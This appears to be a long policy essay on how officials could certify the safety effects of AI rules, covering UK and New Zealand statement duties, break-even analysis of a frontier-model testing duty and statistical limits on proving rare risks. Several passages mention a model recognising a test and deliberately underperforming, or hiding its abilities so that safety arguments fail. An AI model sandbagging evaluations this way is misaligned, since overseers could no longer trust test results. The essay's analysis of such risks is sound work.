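This is a narrower claim than a forecast of the state of the environment, because the minister only has to compare two sets of legal protections. A similar statement would suit bills that repeal or pre-empt AI rules. An official could honestly certify that a bill keeps every existing safeguard, or list the ones it removes, without estimating the chance of catastrophe. But a bill that kept every safeguard would get the same favourable statement even if those safeguards had been useless or new models had made them obsolete.

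In 2025 a section 20 statement contributed to proposed changes to the Planning and Infrastructure Bill. Angela Rayner, the minister responsible for the bill, stated that it would not reduce environmental protection. In May the Office for Environmental Protection, an independent watchdog set up under the same Act as section 20, advised her that it would. In July the government proposed amendments to strengthen the bill's safeguards. Conservation groups had also been campaigning for changes, so the amendments cannot be credited to the watchdog alone, but the minister's statement had given it a specific claim to contradict.

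### New Zealand divides the job

Under New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Act, an official makes the finding and the minister remains responsible for the political decisions. The duties to make statements took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the Ministry for Regulation's *The Regulatory Standards Act*.

Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), as it stood late in its passage, the chief executive of the responsible agency makes a "consistency accountability statement". The chief executive, who must act independently of ministers, confirms that the agency has reviewed the proposed law, and the process of developing it, against a list of principles, and summarises any inconsistency. The principles cover liberty, personal security, property, consultation and other matters, and include an expectation that a law's benefits will exceed its costs. The responsible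 minister, or whoever makes a regulation, then briefly explains the reasons for any inconsistency.

| | UK, section 19 | UK, section 20 | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition | The bill is compatible with Convention rights | The bill does not reduce existing legal protection of the environment | The agency has reviewed the law against the principles and reports any inconsistency |
| Who makes it | Minister in charge of the bill | Minister in charge of the bill | Agency's chief executive |
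| If the finding is unfavourable | Minister says so and may proceed | Minister says so and may proceed | Minister or maker gives reasons and may proceed |

A chief executive has no separate option to decline, because an unfavourable review goes into the same statement. Franks Ogilvie's *Regulatory Standards Act 2025* confirms that a law can progress despite a conflict with the principles, and that a breach does not affect its validity. If there is no time to review a government amendment before Parliament considers it, the statements can come later. For an urgent change to an AI bill, that would be too late to inform the vote.

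David Seymour, New Zealand's regulation minister, expects voters to enforce the Regulatory Standards Act. In the New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Standards Act takes effect, Board ready for work* (2026), he said the Act would show them who was imposing costs and why. A new Regulatory Standards Board will review the quality of statements on bills. New Zealand already had regulatory impact statements, but a supporter of the bill called them "sadly ignored" in a speech published as Scoop's *Regulatory Standards Bill*. Seymour answers that the new duties are in statute and have a watchdog.

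It is too early to tell whether these consistency requirements will work. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Consistency with principles of responsible regulation* records a review in August 2026 that found no inconsistencies, and the commission supplied a statement explaining why there were none. XRB's *Consistency Accountability Statements* lists several statements for accounting standards. Neither body makes rules that would test a chief executive's independence. A harder test will come when an official has to report that the costs of a bill the minister favours exceed its benefits.

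### The document or the work behind it?

A required statement might change decisions because people read it, or because officials have to examine the question before they write it. If readers matter most, changes should come after publication, as they did with the British planning bill and the American airport rule. If the preparation matters most, officials will have fixed or dropped bad proposals before publication, and the published statements will show few problems.

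Most section 19 statements look routine. Government lawyers may be removing conflicts with human rights while bills are still in draft, or ministers may be signing whatever they are given. The published wording is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require the earlier drafts and the legal advice on them, which governments normally keep confidential.

The evidence for publication is therefore better, but partly because publication is easier to observe. The two explanations also overlap. An official who expects a hostile watchdog or a lawsuit has more reason to prepare carefully, so the threat of scrutiny can improve a proposal even if nobody challenges it.

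The Supreme Court's railway decision may help to separate the effect of preparing a statement from the effect of fearing the courts. Now that American judges defer more to agencies, researchers could compare environmental statements from before and after May 2025. If agencies still study as many alternatives and adopt as many protective measures, the habit of preparing a statement was probably a large part of why they did so before. If they cut back, fear of the courts was probably the reason they had done more. The comparison won't fully isolate the decision's effect, because the page limits and the loss of the common regulations came at nearly the same time.

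For a frontier AI rule, both routes depend on timing. Once an agency has settled the compute threshold, the exemptions and the start date, a safety analysis can change little. Publishing a draft analysis before then gives the agency's staff, and outside experts who know the models better, a chance to alter the rule.

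## How would one estimate what a frontier model rule does for safety?

Suppose a federal agency proposes a rule requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to report the results. The rule sets no pass mark, so the developer still decides whether to release the model. To sign a rule statement, an official would have to estimate how much this requirement changes the chance or size of a catastrophe.

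### From a legal duty to a lower risk

The testing rule lowers the risk only if a developer runs a test it would otherwise have skipped, the test finds a real danger, and the developer then responds effectively. The table divides this sequence into five steps, with an invented figure for each.

| Link | Where the evidence could come from | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the dangerous models | Training records; incidents involving smaller models | 80% of the risk comes from covered models |
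| Developers run tests they would have skipped | Published model reports, state filings, audits | 25% of that risk comes from models that get an adequate test only because of the rule |
| The tests find the danger | Blind trials on models with deliberately hidden capabilities | 50% |
| The developer acts on the finding | Release dates, changes to safeguards, internal records | 60% |
| The action reduces harm | Attempts to defeat the safeguards, incident reports, expert judgement | Removes half of the risk |

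Multiplying these figures gives the share of the risk that the rule removes, which is 3 percent. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the rule is 4 in 1,000, the rule lowers it by 0.012 percentage points, or about 1 in 8,000. Estimating the yearly chance without the rule is a separate problem.

The evidence is strongest for the second link. The Commerce Department thought in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its computing threshold, so an agency could ask each what it tests. The evidence is weakest for the last link, because a safeguard that stops researchers in a trial may not stop a determined attacker.

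Small errors also compound. If the true figure at every link is a fifth lower than the estimate, the rule does only a third as much good as the agency thinks. The links aren't independent either, because a developer that skips tests unless the law requires them is probably less likely than its competitors to act on a bad result. The agency should therefore estimate how that developer would respond rather than use an average dominated by careful companies.

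A rule can also reduce the size of a catastrophe. Suppose the tests lead developers to prepare for a quick shutdown, which cuts the expected damage of a catastrophe from $1 trillion to $900 billion but leaves its annual chance at 4 in 1,000. The smaller damage is worth $400 million a year, a benefit that would be left out of an assessment based only on probability.

### Side effects

The agency also has to count the dangers and losses that the rule creates. Economists use the term "risk-risk analysis" for comparing the risks a policy reduces with those it increases. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for a free-market think tank, the economist Broughel recommends it as one of three ways to rank AI policies, along with cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis.

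Delay is the most obvious side effect. Broughel illustrates the harm with golden rice, a crop engineered to supply beta-carotene, which European rules on modified organisms kept off the market. For a frontier model, the loss from a week's delay is the value the new model would have provided beyond the old one in that week. If the improvement is worth $2 billion a year to users, the loss is about $38 million.

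Developers might also move their laboratories abroad to avoid a rule on training. They would have little reason to move if the rule applied to anyone who releases a model to American users. Broughel worries that pauses and bans would hold back well-intentioned developers and give malicious ones the advantage. A few weeks of testing would presumably have much less of this effect than a ban. An agency could look for early signs of relocation by tracking where companies build new training sites and which countries get their models first.

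Developers may take staff and computing power for the required tests from their other safety work, and this is the side effect most likely to undo the rule's benefit. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that gives 50 percent of its computing to capability research, 45 percent to serving customers and 5 percent to safety research. In this model, extra safety research delays new capabilities if its computing is taken from capability research, but not if it is taken from serving customers.

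In this model, slowing development doesn't always make it safer. Each step up in capability brings some danger, however quickly the developer takes it, and more danger builds up with every month that a dangerous model is in use. Slowing down adds months of exposure, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn.

In Gan's model, extra safety research paid for by customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario, not as estimates of the real probability. They also apply only to research, which produces knowledge that makes later AI models safer. A compulsory test that repeats what the developer already knows doesn't add to that knowledge, and if the developer pays for the test out of the 5 percent, the rule could make its models more dangerous.

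### What would happen without the rule?

Most leading developers already run tests like these, and California already requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a baseline of "no testing" would overstate the federal rule's effect.

But current practice may not last. A company can drop a voluntary test when a competitor is about to overtake it, and state law lets it weaken its framework. The agency therefore has to forecast what each developer would do without the rule in each year that it applies. If nine of ten developers test properly now and two of them would stop within three years, the rule adds one tester at first and three later. Much of the rule's value comes from preventing developers from abandoning their current safety practices.

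The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) faced a similar choice of baseline in 2024, when it proposed permanent cybersecurity rules for pipelines and railways. The Record reports that the rules would formalise temporary directives the agency had issued since the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. Making the directives permanent would change little if they would otherwise have stayed in force, but it could change a lot if they would otherwise have expired. An agency that doesn't know which to expect can calculate the effects against both baselines.

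The agency must then use the same baseline for costs and benefits. Suppose developers would run four in five of the required tests without the rule, and every test costs the same. If the agency counted the cost of every test but the benefit of only the tests the rule added, it would overstate the rule's cost fivefold. The European Commission made a similar mistake when it counted the savings from delaying the AI Act but not the lost protection.

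### Break-even analysis

An agency that can't estimate the benefits can turn the problem round and ask how large they would have to be. For a rule meant to prevent one kind of disaster, the calculation is:

required yearly fall in probability = yearly cost ÷ loss avoided

If the testing rule costs $100 million a year, the results are:

| Loss from the catastrophe | Required fall in its yearly chance |
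|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $100 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 0.001 percentage points |

An official who assumes a $1 billion loss, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage, would have to believe that the rule prevents one such event every ten years to justify it. If the assumed loss is $1 trillion, preventing one every 10,000 years is enough. The rule and its cost are the same in both cases, so whether the rule seems justified depends on the size of the loss the official assumes.

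A rule also can't remove more risk than there is. If the yearly chance of a loss is 4 in 1,000, a rule that costs $100 million a year and eliminates that chance is justified only if the loss would be at least $25 billion. If the rule lowers the chance by 0.012 percentage points, which is the chain's estimate, the loss would have to be about $830 billion.

*Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, presents break-even analysis as a way for analysts to help when an important benefit can't be quantified. The final choice still depends on the values of the president and appointed officials, but they have to judge a specific claim, such as whether a testing duty could plausibly prevent a trillion-dollar disaster once every 10,000 years.

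### How the method worked for security rules

The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for rules against terrorism, which pose a similar problem because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. When the government proposed new document requirements for people crossing its land borders, RAND found the data and methods too weak to estimate the benefits, so it combined break-even analysis with a model of terrorism risk. Such a model estimates the expected yearly loss, and the agency can then calculate what share of that loss the rule must remove to break even. For the AI rule, a 4 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $4 billion a year, and the rule would have to remove 2.5 percent of it.

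Two of the department's rules on airline passengers show how much the result depends on the loss assumed from an attack. Both required airlines to send passenger details to the government so that it could stop suspected terrorists from boarding. One covered international flights, and the other, Secure Flight, would start with domestic ones. In a letter to the department, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, OIRA (2007), pointed out that the least costly attack in the Secure Flight analysis cost more than the most costly attack in the other analysis. The attacks were very similar, if not identical. OIRA asked the department to include at least one less costly attack in the Secure Flight analysis so that readers could compare the two rules.

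Officials who can choose the loss used to assess each rule could assume a trillion-dollar catastrophe for a rule they like and only a billion-dollar one for a rule they want to drop. An agency that assesses AI rules could prevent this by publishing a standard set of losses and using it for every rule, including repeals.

A break-even table also contains no evidence that the rule works. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that grades federal analyses, reviewed a TSA proposal on aircraft security that used break-even calculations for four attack scenarios. It gave the analysis four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty, but no points for empirical evidence that such rules affect outcomes. The table shows how much the rule must achieve, and the agency still needs the chain of evidence to argue that the rule will achieve it.

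Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, found that security rules had largely not undergone the cost-benefit analysis that is routine for transport and environmental rules. Someone may still ask for the evidence after a rule is final. According to the *TWIC Report to Congress* from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the department finalised a rule in 2016 that required some ports to check workers' identity cards electronically, and in 2018 Congress delayed the rule until DHS had assessed the whole card programme.

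### Comparing alternatives

A rule can be better than no action and still be worse than an alternative. Broughel sets out nine options for the safety of self-driving cars, including no action, voluntary testing guidelines, liability laws, a federal incident database and compulsory testing before deployment. He warns regulators against studying only different versions of compulsory testing. In its letter on Secure Flight, OIRA similarly wanted the department to analyse a shorter deadline for passenger details than the proposed 72 hours before departure, because the rule for international flights accepted them up to 30 minutes before.

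The next table compares the testing duty with two alternatives. It again uses invented figures and ignores side effects on risk. The last option adds a pass mark, so a developer must act on every dangerous result instead of 60 percent of them.

| Option | Yearly cost | Fall in yearly chance | Break-even loss, compared with doing nothing | Break-even loss, compared with the option above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
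| Do nothing | $0 | 0 | – | – |
| Voluntary testing standard | $20 million | 0.008 points | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| Duty to test | $100 million | 0.012 points | $830 billion | $2 trillion |
| Duty to test, with a pass mark | $300 million | 0.02 points | $1.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

Compared with doing nothing, the duty to test is worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than $830 billion. But the voluntary standard achieves two-thirds of the risk reduction for a fifth of the cost, so the extra $80 million for the duty is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would cost more than $2 trillion. Above $2.5 trillion, the pass mark is better than the duty. On these figures, the duty to test is the best of the four options only for losses between $2 trillion and $2.5 trillion, which an agency would miss if it compared the duty only with doing nothing.

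Cost-effectiveness analysis divides each option's cost by the reduction in risk, so it doesn't require agreement on the size of the loss. The voluntary standard costs $2.5 billion for each percentage point of risk reduction, and the duty to test costs about $8.3 billion. Broughel thinks this method can suit existential risks, where the main goal is to avoid a disaster. It can rank the options but doesn't show whether the extra safety is worth the money.

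The agency might also leave out an option because the law doesn't allow it. The Mercatus Center studied the Department of Homeland Security's rules and found most of the analyses seriously incomplete. It recommended that agencies analyse all reasonable alternatives, even those that would need a new law. If a statute allowed the agency to require tests but not to set a pass mark, the analysis could still show Congress how a pass mark would affect safety.

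Options can also differ in how easily the agency can reverse them. In a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Gibson and Tang suggest treating AI regulation as an investment with "real options", meaning opportunities to delay, expand, revise or abandon it as evidence arrives. Suppose the testing duty has a 30 percent chance of working and bringing $300 million of benefits a year, and brings none otherwise. The expected benefit is $90 million a year, less than the $100 million annual cost, so a ten-year commitment has an expected loss of $100 million. If the agency can learn after two years whether the duty works, and drops it if it doesn't, the expected gain is $460 million before discounting.

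That example assumes two years are enough to learn the answer. Two years without a catastrophe would show almost nothing, because there probably wouldn't have been one anyway. A review could only measure earlier steps, such as how many tests found a danger and what developers did next. The agency would have to collect that information from the start.

### Could cost-benefit review stop a frontier rule?

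American agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse large rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, issued this guidance in 2003 and replaced it in 2023. In February 2025 OMB withdrew the new version and reinstated the old one, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. The 2003 Circular recommends a break-even calculation, which it also calls a "threshold" analysis, when effects that nobody can quantify are likely to be important.

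According to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a rule is economically significant if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, so the testing duty would qualify. When OMB introduced the 2003 Circular, it said rules with an impact above $1 billion would need a formal probability analysis. If that impact includes benefits, an agency that claimed a large safety benefit would have to do a harder analysis than one that claimed a small one.

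Independent agencies used to be exempt from this review. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) now requires them to submit their rules to OIRA, so making a new AI regulator independent would no longer exempt it.

The review rarely stops a rule. Susan Dudley, who signed the Secure Flight letter as head of OIRA, later wrote that agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during review and that OIRA returns fewer than 1 percent. Some agencies probably weaken or abandon proposals before submitting them, and these figures don't count those cases. But a weak analysis probably won't prevent a frontier model rule, or its repeal, if the president wants it.

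Courts usually require an agency to give reasons for a rule, but they don't require its numbers to be correct. A judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency can't explain its choices, but will generally accept a choice that experts dispute. Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, has speculated that a court would uphold a $600 million rule against financial crises even if the agency hadn't quantified the benefits. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Courts may now be more likely to strike down a frontier model rule because the agency lacked the power to make it than because its estimates were poor.

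Congress can also waive the requirement for a cost-benefit analysis. The TSA points out that the law on urgent transport security directives applies despite any executive order that requires one. Presidents can add other requirements. A 2025 order directs agencies to identify ten existing rules or guidance documents to eliminate for each new one. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* observes that the White House has celebrated individual repeals in recent announcements without showing that agencies meet the ten-for-one requirement. If officials enforced that requirement, it could block a rule whose benefits clearly exceeded its costs.

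Broughel thinks AI rules need more of this discipline. He wants regulators to have evidence that the problem is real and systemic, set a clear goal, and rank a broad set of alternatives before they act. This is sensible advice for most rules, but a frontier rule may have to be in place before any harm occurs. A duty to test would produce some of the evidence he asks for, and he says that information requirements can leave companies more flexibility than direct controls.

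He also argues for "resilience" over prevention by regulation. By resilience he means relying on markets and the wealth they create to cope with dangers. In a table of eight scenarios, resilience is the better choice in four, and either approach could be better in the other four. But the four that favor resilience are defined so that advanced AI is impossible or harmless, or the desired outcome is out of reach, so prevention can't help in them. Counting scenarios also doesn't show how likely each one is, and wealth is of little use if society doesn't survive the danger.

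Broughel's strongest objection is that a small chance of saving humanity can seem to justify almost any cost. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 quadrillion, the testing duty needs to lower its yearly chance by only one in ten million to justify its cost, and nobody could check whether it does. He warns against "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which someone extracts money from you by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly false. But if the duty instead raised the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million, by drawing people away from better safety work, the same arithmetic would give an equally strong reason to reject it. A huge potential loss makes it more important to know whether a rule raises or lowers the risk, but isn't in itself a reason to regulate.

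Gibson and Tang conclude that the potential for near-existential harm justifies erring on the side of caution. Broughel agrees with Sunstein that this "precautionary principle" gives no guidance, because acting and not acting both carry risks. The principle does fail as a complete decision rule for that reason, but it still makes sense as a tie-breaker when the evidence suggests that a regulation lowers the risk without showing by how much.

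### A specimen statement

A rule statement can certify only the direction of the rule's effect, without claiming that the benefits exceed the costs. The official in the invented example below does this, and says which parts of the case rest on measurement and which on opinion.

> The Administrator certifies that, compared with existing state law and a gradual decline in voluntary testing, the duty to test frontier models before release is more likely than not to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion or more. The Administrator does not certify that the benefits exceed the costs. Ten developers released 24 covered models last year and, according to their records, 18 of these went through every test the rule requires. In blind trials, the tests found a deliberately hidden dangerous capability in 11 of 20 models. Agency economists expect the rule to cost $100 million a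 year more than the baseline, so it breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Agency staff and six outside experts judge that the reduction would be between 0.002 and 0.03 points. One expert thought the rule would raise the risk, and the agency has published that expert's reasons. Nobody has measured how well the developers' safeguards stop real attackers. The agency does not know how much staff time developers will take from other safety work, or how quickly voluntary testing would decline without the rule. Within two years, the agency will publish how many tests found a danger and what developers changed as a result. If the tests have changed no release, the Administrator will withdraw this certification and reconsider the rule.

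## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be stated well enough to sign?

The official in the specimen statement certified that a rule would probably lower the risk of a catastrophe, but not how large that risk was. The earlier examples assumed a yearly chance of 4 in 1,000. Since 2025, researchers, forecasters and AI companies have published estimates and ratings, and in some the top of the range is more than 50 times the bottom. A range that wide makes it hard to certify any single figure.

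### What a clean record proves

Even if a system has never caused a disaster, an executive needs more evidence than that to certify that it is safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a similar warning, that a series of operations without a death does not mean there will never be one. It recommended a simple rule that after n operations without a death, the risk per operation could still be as high as 3/n.

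The rule follows from basic probability. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent; any higher p would make a clean record even less likely. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives upper bounds on the failure rate of 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50. To certify a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

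For AI catastrophes, it is natural to treat each year as one trial. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above 53 percent. Showing from the record alone that the yearly chance is below 4 in 1,000 would take about 750 years without one.

Developers can run far more tests than that, but their tests rarely meet the rule's conditions. If 30,000 prompts are variations on 100 ideas, they may reveal little more than 100 prompts would, and the bound is then 3 percent. Developers must also restart the count for each new version of the model, unless they can show that it fails no more often than the old one. Attackers search for a prompt that works and reuse it, rather than picking prompts at random. Even in ordinary use, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail 100 times a day if it answered a million requests a day.

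Published test results can be hard to use for this purpose. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits one selected claim per developer. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be treated as a number of independent trials. If a result is reported as 0 percent without a denominator, it can't be used to calculate a bound on the true rate.

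Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts, sees no harmful answers, and wants to know whether the model gives them at some rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, it multiplies them by only 1.3, and at 1 in 100,000 the odds barely change. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore support a certificate about common failures but not about rare ones.

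Kaur proposes a more discriminating test rather than a longer one. If a team of attackers would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. But this calculation requires knowing both rates, and Kaur's are illustrative. A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms would also make the result unreliable.

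A record without major incidents is still some evidence of safety. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against its developer's intentions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Relying on that record is reasonable for dangers that would appear quickly, but a few weeks are very weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a thousand years.

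*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the 3/n rule as too pessimistic, especially when an analyst combines several such bounds, because the pessimism compounds. That is a good reason not to use 3/n as a best estimate, but someone certifying that a risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Since the record can't establish a very low risk, a developer has to argue for it, perhaps from the model's limited abilities and the strength of its safeguards. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any probability reached this way holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the actual probability is:

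P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the reader's estimate, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. Over 90 percent of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, and giving the report's figure to more decimal places would not change that.

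Under this formula, an executive who accepts those two guesses about flaws can't honestly certify a risk below 10 in a million, however reassuring the argument is. If the executive instead puts the chance of a flaw at 10 percent, the limit rises to 100 in a million.

Ord and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that bear on whether 1 percent is a fair guess. The first is a study of biomedical papers, of which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is presumably higher. The second is the error rate in hospital drug charts, where staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time even though lives depend on it.

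"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail. In an AI safety argument, the theory might be that tests reveal what a model can do, the model might be a list of the ways it could cause harm, and the calculations would include the scoring. If each part independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 3 percent chance of failing.

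Anthropic provided a real example of a false premise in August 2026. It runs automatic filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that the filters had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Any argument in that period that assumed the filters covered all use was unsound. To its credit, the company found and published the error itself, but for most of a year an executive could have signed a statement based on such an argument in good faith.

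Ord and colleagues accept that an unsound argument could just as easily overstate a moderate risk as understate it. When the stated figure is one in a million, however, there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower and a lot of room for it to be higher, so the correction matters most for reassuring certificates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. A physicist discussing the chance that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

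A second, independent argument greatly lowers the estimated chance of a catastrophe. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of a flaw, both are flawed in only 1 of 10,000 cases, and the total in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. But two AI safety arguments may rely on the same tests, and a model that hid its abilities in those tests would defeat both.

### How large could the loss be?

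A signer who certifies an expected loss, rather than a probability, also has to know how bad the worst cases are. Economists call losses heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a 10 percent yearly chance, a $10 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance, and each further tenfold increase in size is a tenth as likely. Every size then adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who stops at $100 billion gets $300 million, and one who continues to $10 trillion gets $500 million. No one can tell from experience which analyst stopped in the right place.

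In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman extended this reasoning to an extreme case for climate change. He showed that if the tail is heavy enough and people would give up almost anything to avoid ruin, the expected loss is not finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions about the tail and people's fear of ruin. He also noted that societies don't spend without limit on other remote disasters, such as asteroid strikes. Robert Pindyck argued that if the possible loss has a ceiling, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. The critics seem right that a heavy tail doesn't by itself justify unlimited precaution. But if the answer depends on the ceiling the analyst chooses, the signer has to disclose that assumption.

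Climate economists at least have physical models of extreme outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites Weitzman's later work on these outcomes as an example, and contrasts it with frontier AI, where analysts can't even list the possible extreme events.

An official can avoid part of the problem by certifying the chance that losses will exceed a stated amount, such as $1 billion. This chance does not depend on whether the worst case is $10 billion or $10 trillion. But such a statement does not distinguish a bad cyberattack from the collapse of civilisation.

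### Asking experts

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds many recorded incidents of AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks, but says the evidence on catastrophic risk comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. The simplest way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is therefore to ask experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants thought AI would not match such a team until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already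 done so by April 2025.

The experts were therefore wrong by years about when AI would gain the capability, and their estimate of the risk depended on that date. An official who certified 0.3 percent because the capability seemed years away would have had to multiply the figure by five within months. The mistake didn't affect the conditional forecast, "1.5 percent if AI passes this test", because that forecast didn't depend on the date.

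Experts can also give estimates that look strange when combined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. They aren't independent, since one event could fall under several headings, so the combined chance should be lower. But it is unclear how many of the experts considered what their answers implied together.

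### Building a model from test results

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors, including how many people have the ability, how many would try, and how likely an attempt is to spread. Righetti then changes some of these factors to reflect an AI that passes specified tests of how much it helps people without specialist training. Six experts and five top forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures.

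| Estimate of the yearly chance | Before AI passes the tests | After, without new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's median | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' 90% range | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% to 3.3% |

Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Under Righetti's model, someone who wanted to be 95 percent sure of a ceiling could certify only that the yearly chance is below 13 percent, which is probably true but would not reassure anyone.

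The estimated increase in the chance is more reliable than the estimates of the chance itself. Righetti and the reviewers both expected the chance to rise by a factor of six or seven, although they disagreed about where it started and how high it could go. The reviewers were commenting on a finished model, so their figures were presumably not fully independent.

Models of cybercrime have more data but face similar trouble. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage results, first without AI and then with it. In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage.

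Nine human experts gave estimates for one of these models, which describes an attack on smaller firms by ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment). The researchers then had a language model simulate the experts. On average, its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the humans' figures as with the simulated experts'. The distribution based on the humans' estimates was so lopsided that its average lay above the middle half of the values, as expected if a few extreme outcomes dominate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, let alone for certification.

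Other researchers have tried to turn such models into limits that an auditor could enforce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range spans a factor of ten, even though cybercrime happens every day. For biological weapons, the paper concludes that the evidence is too thin to set any numerical limit. This doesn't really contradict Righetti, whose model is meant to inform a decision rather than to determine whether a company has broken a rule.

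### Imagining what has not happened

All these models start with a list of possible attacks, and an event missing from the list gets a probability of zero. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Repeating the exercise moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

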